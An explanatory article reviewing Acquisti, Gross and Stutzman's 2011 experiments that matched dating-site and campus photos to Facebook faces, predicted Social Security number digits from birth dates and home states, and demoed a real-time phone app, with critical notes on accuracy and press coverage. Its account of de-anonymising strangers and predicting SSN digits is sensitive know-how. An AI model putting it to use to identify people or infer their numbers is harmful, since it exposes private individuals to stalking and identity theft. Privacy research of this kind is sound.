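# Alessandro Acquisti's experiments in identifying people from Facebook photos

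## What the study asked and how face matching works

In 2010 and 2011 Alessandro Acquisti, Ralph Gross and Fred Stutzman of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether ordinary face recognition software and public Facebook photos were enough to identify strangers by name. They compared Facebook photos with pictures of people who used pseudonyms on a dating site, and found a likely match for about 1 in 10 of them. On a college campus they photographed volunteers with a webcam and matched about 1 in 3 to a photo on Facebook. They then predicted some of the volunteers' interests and parts of their Social Security numbers, and built a phone app to demonstrate the whole process.

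By 2010, government agencies and large companies had used face recognition for years, mostly for security and policing. In *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014), Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman asked whether outsiders, such as a merchant or a curious acquaintance, could now do it too, without access to police files or Facebook's own servers. Acquisti told a US Senate subcommittee in *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2012) that the team had therefore used only off-the-shelf software, a modest amount of rented computing power and photos that users had made public. He pointed out that governments and companies already had better tools and far more photos. They could probably have done better, but the same hit rates might not hold for a whole country, because the team searched one city and one college, and a search gets harder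 as the number of faces grows.

### The researchers and the publications

Acquisti trained as an economist and studies the economics of privacy, which covers what people gain and lose by disclosing personal information and how they decide what to disclose. He came to face recognition through research on social networks that he and Gross began in 2005. Gross was the face recognition expert of the three, and Stutzman was the expert on online social networks. Both were postdoctoral fellows at the time.

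Carnegie Mellon University's press release *Face Recognition Software, Social Media Sites Increase Privacy Risks* (2011) came out on 1 August. The team presented the work on 4 August at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. The programme entry, Black Hat's *Faces Of Facebook* (2011), had the subtitle "Or, How The Largest Real ID Database In The World Came To Be". Real ID was a federal standard for identity cards that many Americans resisted, and the joke was that they had meanwhile built something similar themselves by posting profile photos.

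Acquisti and colleagues published the journal version, which gives the details of the experimental design, in the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality* in December 2014. For more than three years before that, journalists and politicians relied mostly on a talk, some slides and Acquisti's testimony.

### Re-identification, and why a face works for it

The study belongs to a line of privacy research on re-identification, which means linking an unnamed record or photo to a named person by matching it against a second set of data that includes names. In the classic case, from the 1990s, the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data with the patients' names deleted, and Governor William Weld assured the public that this protected their privacy. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, set out to find Weld's own records. She knew that he lived in Cambridge,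 a city of 54,000 people and seven ZIP codes, and she bought the city's voter rolls for twenty dollars. Both data sets listed date of birth, sex and ZIP code, and she found the governor's hospital records by matching on those.

Neither list was much use alone, because one had the diagnoses and the other had the names. Sweeney later calculated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out 87% of people in the United States. Matching can also work without a second database. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney used newspaper stories about hospital visits to find the matching record in Washington State's "anonymized" health data 43% of the time. But a match can be wrong. If a man with Weld's date of birth and ZIP code had never registered to vote, he would not be on the rolls, and his hospital records could be mistaken for the governor's.

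A face can link separate records about the same person, as a ZIP code and birthday can. Dating sites warn members not to give names, phone numbers or addresses, but encourage them to post pictures of themselves. A member may well have a Facebook account under her real name, with a similar picture. Because her face can connect the pseudonymous profile and the named account to the woman passing on the street, Acquisti and colleagues call the face a "conduit" between a person's online and offline worlds. A face is also hard to protect. It is more or less permanent, unlike a pseudonym, which anyone can drop in a minute, and a stranger can photograph it from a distance without its owner noticing.

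The idea was several years old by the time of Black Hat. In *Information Revelation and Privacy in Online Social Networks*, Gross and Acquisti (2005) mentioned a related study that used a commercial face recognizer on photos from Friendster, an early social network that showed only first names. The software had correctly linked Friendster photos to photos on Carnegie Mellon web pages that named the people pictured.

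Sweeney could check whether two ZIP codes were identical, but two photos of the same person differ unless someone has posted the same file twice. Face-matching software therefore has to measure how similar two photos are, and someone has to decide how much similarity counts as a match.

### How software matches a face

Face matching begins with face detection, which determines whether a photo contains a face and where it is, before any attempt to identify the person. This step filters out pictures of cartoons and cars, along with some real faces that are too small, too dark or turned too far from the camera.

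The software then converts each face into a template, or faceprint, which is a numerical description of the face. It compares these templates rather than the pictures themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that evaluates such products, tested ten suppliers' algorithms in 2010. Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010*, found templates of roughly 5 to 75 kilobytes. The contents of the templates are trade secrets and there is no common format, so one company's product can't use a template from another's.

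Comparing two templates produces a matching score, which measures how alike the two faces are. Acquisti's team used PittPatt, a commercial program that former Carnegie Mellon researchers had developed and that Google bought days before the Black Hat talk. The team's version gave scores from −1.5 (a sure non-match) to 20 (a sure match). A score of 20 usually meant that the same photo was in both sets. The probability that two photos show the same person depends on both the score and how likely they were to match before the comparison, so a high score alone does not give that probability.

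To identify someone, the software compares a photo of the unnamed person, called the probe, with every face in the gallery, the set of photos to be searched. It then lists the candidates in order of score. NIST's testers distinguish two ways of using the list. An investigator can judge the top candidates by eye, perhaps the first 50, or an operator can set a threshold and accept only pairs that score above it.

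Face-matching software ranks the faces in its gallery even when none of them belongs to the person in the probe photo, and the top match may still look convincing. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, call this situation open-set identification, where the task is to decide whether the person is in the gallery at all. The dating-site experiment was of this kind, since many of the site's members had no Facebook photo in the gallery.

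### Checking one claim and searching a gallery

At a passport gate, the software makes one comparison, between the traveller's live face and the photo in the passport, to check that the traveller is who they claim to be. Specialists call this verification. A false reject occurs when the software turns away the right person, and a false accept, or false match, occurs when it accepts photos of two different people. If the operator sets the threshold so that the software accepts one in 1,000 comparisons between different people, an impostor has a 0.1% chance of getting through, which might be tolerable at a passport gate.

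Now keep the same threshold and search a gallery. The one in the dating-site experiment held 110,984 faces. With *N* faces in the gallery and a false match rate of *f* per comparison, the expected number of false matches for one probe is *N* × *f*, here

110,984 × 0.001 ≈ 111.

A search with one photo of a stranger would return about 111 wrong people, whether or not the right person was in the gallery. If the right person was in the gallery and passed the threshold, a candidate picked at random from the resulting 112 or so would be the right one less than 1% of the time. To expect only one false match per search, the operator would need a false match rate of about 1 in 111,000.

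Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also throws out correct ones. Grother and colleagues say the threshold has to rise as the gallery grows, because the number of high-scoring wrong faces rises roughly in proportion. In their test on 1.6 million police mugshots, an algorithm from the company Cognitec missed more than half of the people who were in the gallery when it was set so that only one search in 10,000 produced a false match.

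Acquisti's team had people look at the highest-ranked faces instead of relying on a fixed threshold. This avoids the 111 false matches, but the result then depends on how well people can tell apart two strangers who look alike.

PittPatt was not the best product available. When NIST's testers searched galleries of 80,000 mugshots, it ranked the right person first in 71% of the searches where that person was present, compared with 95% for the most accurate algorithm. With 1.6 million faces, its figure fell to 62%. Mugshots differ from casual photos, so these percentages can't be applied directly to Facebook, but they do support the claim that a middling commercial product was enough for the experiments.

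### Why 2011

Acquisti and colleagues open their paper by noting that face recognition software had by then become much better and that people had put a great many photos of themselves online.

Acquisti and his colleagues cite US government tests of face recognition software. With the threshold set to allow one false accept in 1,000, the best system in 1997 wrongly rejected 54% of genuine pairs. The best system in 2006 rejected 2.6%, and the best in 2010 rejected 0.3%, a 180-fold improvement in thirteen years.

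The 1997 and 2010 figures are not perfectly comparable because they come from different sets of photos. The 1997 figure comes from a set of research photos called FERET, and the 2010 figure, for an algorithm from NEC, comes from visa photos. Grother and colleagues argue that the two sets are about equally difficult, because a baseline algorithm did similarly well on both. On the visa photos alone, the best error rate still fell by a factor of more than 60 in eight years, from 0.2 in 2002 to 0.003 in 2010.

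The figures cannot predict how the experiments would turn out. They describe one-to-one checks, by the best algorithm of the day, on photos of people who sat still and faced the camera. The experiments used PittPatt to search whatever photos people had uploaded. Both the figures and the experiments are now dated. NIST reported that the share of failed searches in its tests fell from 5% in 2010 to 0.2% in 2018, and even the 2018 result is old for this field.

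Identifying people by face matching also needs accessible photos linked to names. By 2010 Facebook's members were uploading 2.5 billion photos a month, and the company's rules helped link them to real names and make some of them public. Facebook required members to use their real names and could cancel the accounts of those who did not. It also encouraged them to tag their friends in photos. From 2009 it made every member's main profile photo public. Its July 2011 policy, which Acquisti quotes, stated that "your name and profile picture do not have privacy settings."

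Many people would probably have used their real names anyway. In 2005, when Facebook did not require full names, Gross and Acquisti examined 100 randomly chosen Carnegie Mellon profiles and judged 89% of the names to be real. In a sample of 100 profile images, 61% were clear enough to recognize the person.

How many named faces did that make in all? In slides for a 2012 webcast, Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman's *Faces of Facebook* (2012), the team described a simple test. They drew 1,906 images at random from Facebook's public directory, which anyone could open without logging in, and the software found exactly one face in 46% of them. Facebook had about 800 million users. Assuming that 90% of them used their real names, the team arrived at

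800 million × 0.46 × 0.90 ≈ 330 million

publicly accessible faces with a name attached. This is a rough number. The 90% comes from Carnegie Mellon, and one campus is a thin basis for a statement about users worldwide. A photo with exactly one face in it may also show the account holder's baby or a favourite singer. But even if the true figure was half as large, it was a bigger collection of named faces than most governments had, and anyone with a web browser could look at it.

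## Matching dating profiles and campus volunteers to Facebook

In the first experiment, the team searched for members of a dating site among the main profile photos of Facebook members in one North American city, a small part of this collection. Acquisti and colleagues do not name the city or the site, but they describe the site as one of the most popular in the United States. They chose a dating site because millions of Americans used such sites and the members had an obvious reason to stay anonymous. None of the dating profiles in the study included a real name, phone number or address.

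### Collecting the faces

Facebook had no way to list everyone in a city, so the team used Google to find profiles that gave the city as current location, mentioned its name, or listed a local university or other major institution. They took each name and main photo from the search engine, without logging in to Facebook. This method missed some residents and included some people who lived elsewhere.

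The search produced 277,978 profiles, of which 274,540 had a main photo. PittPatt detected a face in 38% of those photos, with exactly one face in 80,040 and more than one in 23,137. Acquisti's team reports that the gallery contained 110,984 "unique" faces, but photos with those counts should contain at least 126,314. The team may have dropped duplicates or unusable faces, but doesn't explain the difference.

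Local profiles were easier to find on the dating site because it recorded where its members lived. The team found 18,550 profiles within 50 miles of a central ZIP code and kept the 5,818 whose owners listed a borough in the urban area. These members were much more likely than the Facebook users to show their faces, and PittPatt detected at least one face in 4,959 of the profiles (85%). When a member had posted several photos, the software grouped similar faces and built a composite template from them.

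### Scoring and grading the pairs

PittPatt compared each dating profile with every face in the gallery, which makes

4,959 × 110,984 ≈ 550 million pairs.

For each dating profile, the team kept only the Facebook face with the highest score. Because that face could still belong to someone else, they recruited people to judge whether each pair showed the same person.

The coders graded anonymized pairs on a five-point scale, from "Definitely the same person" to "Definitely not the same person". The team mixed in test pairs with a known answer, and kept only coders who had graded at least 30 pairs without getting a test pair wrong. They also removed anyone who disagreed with the majority on more than 30% of pairs. That left 454 coders, and at least five of them graded each pair. They averaged about 150 pairs each and gave some 68,000 grades in all.

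At least two-thirds of the coders saw a definite or likely match for 369 of the 5,818 dating profiles (6.3%). More than half saw one for 610 profiles (10.5%), which is the result Acquisti reported to the Senate subcommittee as "about 10%."

Both percentages include 859 dating profiles that could not produce a match because the software found no face in them. Without those profiles, the rates are 7.4% (369 of 4,959) and 12.3% (610 of 4,959). The rates that include them are better estimates for the site's members as a whole, and the rates that exclude them are better for members who post a clear picture of themselves.

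Comparing the photos took little computing time. Acquisti and his coauthors report that four rented processor cores made all 550 million comparisons in about 15 hours, at roughly 0.00019 seconds per pair. These figures are inconsistent, because the comparisons would take about 29 hours at that speed, and finishing in 15 hours would require about 0.0001 seconds per pair. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, since one person working at the coders' average of 14 seconds per pair would have needed about 2 million hours.

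### How many of the 610 matches were right?

Nobody knows how many of the dating-site matches were correct. Most tests of face recognition use photos of people whose identities the testers already know, so they can check every match. The dating-site members were hiding their identities, so the team had no such ground truth. The authors acknowledge this in a footnote and add that the coders' grades are no substitute for it.

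The coders also disagreed with one another fairly often. The authors report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.40, after merging the five grades into two (match or no match). Kappa measures how far a group of graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement between two coders grading the same pair, and *P*ₑ is the rate expected if they assigned grades at random in the same proportions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common scale puts 0.40 on the border between "fair" and "moderate", although its cut-offs are arbitrary.

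If 15% of all the grades were matches (the paper doesn't give the actual share), a kappa of 0.40 would mean that when one coder called a pair a match, the chance that a second coder would agree was 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.49, or about half. The team calculated kappa after removing the coders who most often disagreed with the majority.

Taking a vote helps when individual coders make random mistakes, but not when most of them make the same one. This design was likely to produce pairs that most coders would misjudge in the same way, because PittPatt searched 110,984 faces for the one most similar to each dating profile. If the right person was missing, the coders saw the closest stranger the software could find.

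White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people handle such lookalikes. They showed 36 students a photo of a passport applicant above eight similar faces, which commercial software had selected from more than a million Australian passport photos. In half the trials, one of the eight was an older photo of the applicant. The students had to find it or say it wasn't there, and for adult applicants they were right only 45% of the time. They did about as badly when the applicant was absent, which White and colleagues attribute to how closely the strangers selected by the software resembled the applicant. In a second test, passport staff who did these checks in their daily work scored no better than untrained people, but a small group of specialist examiners got 69% right.

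Those error rates don't apply directly to Acquisti's coders, who judged single pairs and voted. The adults' two passport photos were almost ten years apart on average, and one person decided each trial alone. But even a much lower error rate would matter, because most of the 4,959 best pairs probably showed two different people. If the coders recognized every genuine match and a majority of them also accepted 5% of the wrong pairs, about 230 of the 610 matches would be false. The remaining 380 would be 6.5% of the dating profiles, close to the stricter of the two published results. If the majority accepted only 1% of the wrong pairs, about 44 matches would be false.

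Some of the matches must be correct, because a pair hardly needs a judge when someone had posted the same picture on both sites. Acquisti and his coauthors don't say how many of the 610 were like this, though that number would give a firm minimum for correct matches.

A correct match could still lead to the wrong name. Many of the Facebook photos showed several people, so the matching face might belong to the account holder's friend or sister. The coders compared faces and could not check whose account it was.

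### Reasons the true figure could be higher

Acquisti and colleagues argue that their method was conservative. They had one Facebook photo per person and looked only at the top match. Some dating-site members had no Facebook account, and the team had searched for city residents differently on the two sites, so the two sets only partly overlapped. Also, 62% of the Facebook photos had no detectable face, so a dating-site member could have an account in the collection and still be impossible to find.

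Of these limits, the restriction to the top match may have mattered least. When Grother and colleagues counted the top ten candidates instead of only the first, PittPatt's success rate on 1.6 million mugshots rose only from 61.9% to 62.3%. Acquisti's team may have used a different version of PittPatt, but the result gives little reason to expect many correct matches in second or third place. Extra photos of each person would probably have helped more. Every algorithm in the NIST test was more accurate when given all the earlier photos of a person instead of one.

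The team could have found more people with better data, but that doesn't make any of the 610 matches more likely to be right. The 10% figure is based on plausible matches, and the share of members a stranger could have identified might have been lower or higher.

### The campus experiment

In the second experiment the team could question the people in the photos. On two weekdays in the autumn it recruited 93 passers-by in the foyer of a college building. Ninety-two percent were students at the college, and all but one had a Facebook profile. Each volunteer sat in front of a laptop with a 1.4-megapixel webcam while the team took three pictures, one from the front and one with the face tilted slightly to each side. While the volunteer filled in a survey on a second laptop, a rented cluster of computers compared the pictures with photos from the college's Facebook network, taking an average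 of 2.9 seconds per person.

To build the gallery, the team started from one profile inside the network and followed members' public lists of friends. They reached 27,371 profiles and 262,130 images, in which PittPatt found 353,234 faces. The team got a single image from 83% of the profiles and none from 3%. The other 3,765 profiles had about 64 images each and supplied 91% of the images. A student who left her albums open, or whose friends did, was therefore much easier to find than one with a single profile picture.

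This time, three graders independently compared each volunteer's webcam pictures with PittPatt's ten highest-ranked Facebook images, rather than with only the top match. All three agreed on a match for 29 of the 93 volunteers, or 31.18%.

People shown a list of ten similar faces may settle for the closest one even when none is right. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about the ranked lists that police use in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. Their experiment gives it little support, because when the right face was absent, participants made fewer false identifications if they saw several faces at once than if they saw them one at a time. Those participants had to memorize the face first, so the task was somewhat different. Requiring all three graders to agree also protected the campus result better than a majority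 vote would have.

The other check took place during the survey. On the third page, each volunteer saw the photos that PittPatt had ranked highest and marked whether they recognized themselves in each one. They found themselves 33.3% of the time. People know their own faces far better than strangers do, so this comes close to the ground truth that the dating-site experiment lacked. However, it can't simply confirm the 31%, because the team used a smaller gallery for the live test and didn't report whether the volunteers who recognized themselves were the same people the graders had matched.

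### What the campus figure means

PittPatt had no chance of finding some of the volunteers. In the survey, 65% were sure that they belonged to the college's Facebook network, 24% were unsure and 10% said they did not belong. The authors add the first two groups together and conclude that they could have identified at most about 89%, which assumes that everyone in the unsure group was a member. On that assumption about 83 volunteers were within reach, and the 29 matches are 35% of them. (The survey percentages fit a total of 89 people, so four volunteers apparently left these questions blank.)

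The highest success rate achievable in practice was probably even lower. PittPatt found a face in only 43% of the network's main profile images, and the team had no other picture of most members. In the NIST test, PittPatt's success rate was 71% among 80,000 mugshots and 78% among 10,000, and the college network's size falls between those two. If every member's photos had been as usable as mugshots, PittPatt might have found around three-quarters of the volunteers who were in the network. It found about a third, and missing and poor photos on Facebook probably explain much of the gap.

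The sample was also small. A 95% confidence interval for 29 out of 93 runs from about 23% to 41%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for any difference between people who agree to sit for a webcam and people who refuse, and the authors have no data on those who refused.

In the survey, 47 percent of the volunteers wrongly believed that their main profile photo was not available to everyone on Facebook. One man told the team beforehand that his privacy settings would stop them from finding him, but they found him in a photo on a friend's profile, which his settings didn't control. A match like that leads to the friend's account, so someone still has to work out the name of the person in the photo.

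### Comparing the two designs

The campus matches are easier to trust, but the task was also easier. The volunteers sat facing the camera and held still in good light. In his slides for a conference talk, *Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*, Acquisti (2011) conceded that nobody is likely to get clean frontal photos of uncooperative strangers on the street. The campus search also covered a far smaller population, since he put the college community at about 25,000 people and the city at about 330,000.

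The journal article is less careful, extrapolating that someone could identify about a third of "subjects walking by the campus building" within seconds. The researchers had photographed only people who stopped and posed. A hidden camera in the same foyer would have caught people looking down, turning away or standing half behind someone else, and the experiment didn't measure how many of them PittPatt could match.

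The dating-site experiment avoided this problem because the members had chosen and uploaded their pictures for their own purposes. Those pictures were also mostly frontal and well lit, but that is how people present themselves on dating sites, and anyone trying to identify them would have had the same pictures. However, the check on the matches was weak. The team could have recruited some members willing to confirm or deny their matches, and even a few dozen would have given a rough idea of how many of the 610 matches were false.

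## From a face to interests and Social Security digits

For the third experiment, the team tried to infer the personal interests and Social Security numbers of the campus volunteers it had identified, who had not told the researchers either. A volunteer's face led to a Facebook profile, which could give a name, interests, a date of birth and a home town. The team then used the birth date and home town to predict part of the Social Security number. Acquisti and colleagues call this process data accretion, a term they take from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, because it builds up facts about a person by using each one to find the next.

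Most of these steps only required reading a profile. The last one, predicting Social Security digits from a birthday and a town, relied on a method that Acquisti and Gross had published in 2009.

### Why the numbers were predictable

The US government introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to track workers' earnings. Banks and other businesses later began accepting the number as proof of identity, as if only its owner could know it. That made it valuable to thieves, and people can rarely get a new number after someone steals theirs.

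Until 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number depended on the state in the applicant's mailing address, the next two followed a published order, and the last four were assigned in ascending order. The number therefore reflected where and when the government had issued it. It used to reveal little about a person's birth, because few people got a number as babies. From 1989, a nationwide anti-fraud programme combined the application with birth registration, and most newborns received a number soon after birth. Someone who knew when and where a person was born then had a good idea of when and where the number was issued.

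Acquisti and Gross (2009), in *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data*, measured how much a person's date and state of birth reveal about their Social Security number. They used the Death Master File, a public list of dead people's Social Security numbers that businesses use to catch impostors. When they sorted the list by state and date of birth, they found that people born close together in the same state had similar numbers. Dead people's numbers could therefore help predict the number of anyone born at about the same time and place.

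Acquisti and Gross tested the method on more than half a million records from the list, leaving out each person's own record when predicting their number. With one attempt, they got the first five digits right for 7% of people born from 1973 to 1988 and 44% of those born from 1989 to 2003. A second attempt raised the younger group's figure to 61%. The method worked best in small states, where fewer births meant the digits changed more slowly. It was right for 90% of people born in Vermont in 1995, but only 2% of those born in California in 1980. They got the complete number right within 1,000 attempts for only 0.8% of the older group and 8.5% of the younger one.

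They also tried the method on 621 living students, using birth dates and home towns from a social network. They checked the predictions against university enrolment records using a procedure that showed them only totals. They got the first five digits right on the first attempt for 6.3% of the students, most of whom came from populous states and were born before the 1989 programme. This test is a better guide than the headline 44% to what the face experiment could achieve because, like that experiment, it relied on what students had posted about themselves.

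### The 2011 change in numbering

On 25 June 2011, the Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random, so the first three digits of a new number no longer correspond to a state. People who already had a number kept it, according to the agency's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*. In 2026, the change therefore protects children up to about age 15 and people who have immigrated since 2011. Nearly all adults born in the United States still have a number from the old system. Acquisti and Gross had pointed out in 2009 that random assignment would do little to protect existing numbers.

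It's unclear how much their study contributed to the change. Acquisti's speaker biography for a 2011 conference lists it as a contributing factor. However, the Social Security Administration's *Protecting the Integrity of Social Security Numbers (SSNs)* (2007) had proposed random assignment two years before the study came out. When it came out, the agency's spokesman, Mark Lassiter, told the press that the agency was already developing the new system "for reasons unrelated to this report". In the same statement, which the Honolulu Advertiser carried, he called the suggestion that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration". The study may still have strengthened the case for the change.

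### Testing the predictions on the volunteers

Seven months after the campus experiment, the team emailed the 29 volunteers it had matched to a Facebook photo and offered them a $10 gift card to complete an online survey. Eighteen (62%) did so. Each saw five interests the team had inferred from their profile, along with predictions of the first five digits of their Social Security number, and said which were right. Volunteers from abroad would have received a number only after arriving in the US, so the team had estimated when and where they arrived from the first US college or job on their profile. The survey software gave the researchers only combined results for the Social Security questions, so they never learned any one person's answer.

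On average, 3.72 of the five interests were correct (67 out of 90 in total), and every volunteer had at least one correct. "Predicted" overstates the result, because the team took the interests from the volunteers' own profiles. A good score mostly confirms that the profile belonged to the right person and was reasonably up to date. The experiment also had no comparison group. Students at the same college have a lot in common, so some might have accepted two or three interests from a random classmate's profile.

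The Social Security result is more impressive. The team got the first five digits right for 3 of the 18 participants (16.67%) in two attempts, and for 5 (27.78%) in four. The team compares the two-attempt figure with a chance rate of 0.0028%.

That chance rate applies to someone who knows nothing about the person. A home town reveals the state, and under the old system the state alone narrowed down the first three digits. In slides for a talk on the study, Acquisti and Gross (2009) put the chance of guessing the first five digits in one attempt at 0.0014% without any information. Knowing the state raised it to 0.012% for New York and 1% for Alaska. The predictions still do far better than guessing from the state. Even if all 18 participants had come from Alaska, two such guesses each would have produced three or more correct answers only about 0.5% of the time.

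The method clearly worked better than guessing, but 18 people are too few to show how well it worked. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 18 runs from about 13% to 51%. The success rate also depends heavily on when and where people were born, and the paper doesn't give the participants' birth years or home states. The method might have done much better at a college with more students from small states.

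### Why only five digits

The team tested the first five of the nine digits because, they argue, a thief who knows those can find the rest by trial and error. Lawmakers had also concentrated on removing the first five digits from public documents, often leaving the last four visible. Acquisti and Gross thought this was a mistake because the first five were the easiest to predict.

Testing complete numbers would have been impractical with so few people. At the 8.5% success rate for the younger group, the team would have found the correct numbers for one or two of 18 participants, after trying up to 1,000 numbers for each person. The experiment did not reveal anyone's Social Security number, because five correct digits still leave 9,999 possible endings. Acquisti told the Senate subcommittee that the team had predicted "portions" of the numbers, but the subheading of Carnegie Mellon University's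 press release had left out that distinction.

### How the volunteers felt about it

Before seeing the predictions, participants rated how uncomfortable they would be if a stranger on the street could know their interests or predict their Social Security number. On a scale from 1 (very comfortable) to 7 (very uncomfortable), the average was 5.11 for interests and 6.17 for Social Security numbers. Afterwards, one participant called the experience "freaky" and wrote that it made them reconsider what they should reveal online.

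Acquisti and his coauthors take these answers as a sign that most people loathe the idea of a stranger identifying them on the street. That conclusion is broader than the survey supports. The survey had 18 participants from one campus, and the two ratings concerned interests and Social Security numbers. A stranger who learned only their names might have bothered them less.

### The success rate of the whole chain

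The 27.78% figure does not mean that someone could photograph 100 students and predict the first five digits for 28 of them. The team first had to identify the person, which it managed for 31.18% of the volunteers. Multiplying the two rates gives

0.3118 × 0.2778 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% of the people photographed, with four attempts each. With two attempts, the estimate is about 5%.

Even the 9% figure is right only if the predictions were equally good for the 11 identified volunteers who didn't answer the survey. The team confirmed correct digits for only 5 of the 93 people it had photographed, or 5.4%. If the predictions were also right for all 11, the total would be 16 of 93, or 17%. The people who answered may have differed from those who didn't. Someone who worries about privacy, for example, might ignore an emailed survey and might also have posted a false birthday.

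A stranger using the method would also have to deal with cases where PittPatt picked out the wrong face. The survey avoided these by inviting only people whom the team's graders had already matched to a Facebook photo. The other volunteers made up roughly two-thirds of the total, and for most of them the top match would lead to somebody else's profile, so the predicted digits would be somebody else's too. The stranger would then have 93 sets of predictions and no easy way to tell which eight or so were right.

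### The phone demonstration

The experiment took months, because the team collected photos beforehand and made and checked the predictions long after the volunteers had left. To show that the same steps could run in real time, the team built an iPhone app. The phone sent a picture of a face to a server, which compared it with Facebook photos that the team had already downloaded. The server also estimated the person's Social Security number and sent it back with a name. The phone then displayed both over a live view of the person's face, a form of augmented reality.

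To work that fast, the app relied on cruder guesses. It accepted the highest-scoring face instead of having people judge the matches. It then took the name on the profile where that photo appeared, even though the face might belong to a friend. The team had designed a better way to identify the face using the connections between Facebook members, but did not adapt it for the phone.

The experiment had taken dates of birth and home towns from the volunteers' own profiles. For birth information, the app instead looked up the person's name on commercial people-search sites and treated the earliest state where they had lived as their state of birth. If several people had the same name, it chose one in the state where the phone was. This method works poorly for students who have moved away to college, especially those with common names.

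The app showed that a phone connected to a server could put a name and a number over someone's face in real time, but Acquisti and colleagues report no accuracy figures for it, and the success rates from the experiment don't apply to it. The screenshots in the paper show invented personal details. Acquisti told the subcommittee that the team had shown the app at the 2011 conference "with no intention of making it publicly available".

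### Beyond Social Security numbers

The researchers chose Social Security numbers as an example of "personally predictable information", their term for sensitive facts that can be inferred about a person from public data. The volunteers didn't need to have posted their numbers anywhere, because the researchers worked from birthdays and home towns on profiles, combined with a list of dead people. Hiding a sensitive fact is therefore not enough if other people can work it out from facts that seem safe to share.

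After the hearing, Senator Al Franken, who chaired the subcommittee, asked what the technology could predict about a stranger. In *Questions for the Record from U.S. Senator Al Franken*, Acquisti (2012) answered that there was no fixed limit, and gave sexual orientation, credit scores and current addresses as examples. Other researchers had already inferred sexual orientation from people's Facebook friends and medical conditions from demographic data. Acquisti argued that someone could apply such methods to a person on the street once face recognition had supplied a name.

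He added that he did not mean "that all sensitive inferences will be equally possible or likely", or that all of them were possible at the time. Their accuracy would depend on how much public data there was and how well the software recognized faces.

This qualification matters because errors build up along the chain. Acquisti describes a "transitive property" of information: if a face leads to a name and the name leads to a sensitive fact, then the face leads to the fact. That is true when every link is certain. But a chain of three independent links, each right 80% of the time, gives the right answer only about half the time.

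Social Security numbers were also unusually easy to predict. A government office had assigned them by a regular rule, and a public file let the researchers work out the rule and test it on half a million people. Sexual orientation and creditworthiness are not assigned by birthday and state, so predictions about them have to rest on looser statistical patterns. The team did not test any of these other inferences on its volunteers.

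## Press coverage, the policy debate and the test of later systems

Carnegie Mellon University publicized the study three days before the Black Hat talk, under a subheading about predicting "Social Security Numbers from People's Faces". It also said that the team had "identified students walking on campus". The team had predicted only five of the nine digits, and its volunteers had sat still in front of a webcam. Later accounts often got the five digits right but kept repeating the claim that the students had been walking on campus.

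### Press coverage

The Wall Street Journal was more careful, judging by a summary on the technology site 9to5Google. It described the people as volunteers, said the researchers had identified a third of them, and put the success rate for the first five digits at about 27%. The summary did not mention that this was 5 people out of 18, so readers could easily mistake it for 27% of everyone photographed.

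The Journal also asked Google, which had just bought PittPatt, for comment. A spokesperson replied that Google wouldn't add face recognition to its products "unless we have strong privacy protections in place". By the following summer, Google's social network had a face recognition feature that was off until a user turned it on. That was consistent with the promise, but Google's limits on its own products didn't stop outsiders from identifying people from public photos, as the experiments had done.

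In December 2011, eWeek's *Facial Recognition Apps Carries Risk of User Privacy Violations, FTC Warns* reported that a researcher had identified 30 percent of students "walking around the CMU campus" and had "positively" identified anonymous members of dating sites. The students had in fact volunteered for the experiment, and nobody had confirmed any of the dating-site matches.

### The Federal Trade Commission

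eWeek was covering a forum on face recognition that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, held on 8 December 2011. Both Gross and Acquisti took part. Gross explained how the technology had developed and why recognizing faces is hard, according to the FTC (2011) in its tweets from the day. The FTC agenda put Acquisti on a panel about the future with Google, the American Civil Liberties Union and face.com, whose software Facebook used to suggest names for people in photos.

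Groups on opposite sides of the regulation debate cited the study. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, quoted it to the FTC as evidence that face recognition was dangerous and needed "adequate regulations". The International Biometrics & Identification Association, a trade group, thought the technology needed more refinement before it could invade privacy as widely as the study suggested. Campus ID News reported that the trade group had concluded the industry still had time to regulate itself.

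In March 2012 the FTC cited the study as an example in a report on consumer privacy. Haynes (2012) reproduced the passage in *FTC’s New Privacy Report Addresses Digital Signage Face Detection Tech*. The agency wrote that the researchers had "in many cases" determined a person's name, location, interests and the first five digits of their Social Security number from a picture alone, and added, "Companies could easily replicate these results." "Many cases" overstates the result for the Social Security digits, which the researchers determined for only five people.

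Four months later, in written testimony to the Senate, the agency was more cautious. It described only the dating-site experiment and warned in a footnote that the results "cannot necessarily be duplicated on larger scale" because the team had worked with one limited area. The footnote cited Acquisti's remarks at the December forum, so the FTC had heard this warning before it published the March report.

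The FTC's staff published their recommendations, *Facing Facts*, in October 2012. They wanted social networks to explain their face recognition features clearly and let users turn them off. They recommended requiring prior consent in only two situations: when a company wants to use images differently from what it promised, and when it would identify an anonymous person to someone who could not otherwise identify them. The second is close to what the team's phone app had demonstrated. The study may have influenced this recommendation, but the FTC's announcement of the report doesn't mention it, and the staff had plenty of other material from the forum and more than 80 public comments.

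According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the staff also warned about a "yet to be designed" app that could identify anyone in range of a phone. Acquisti's team had demonstrated a limited version of such an app 14 months earlier.

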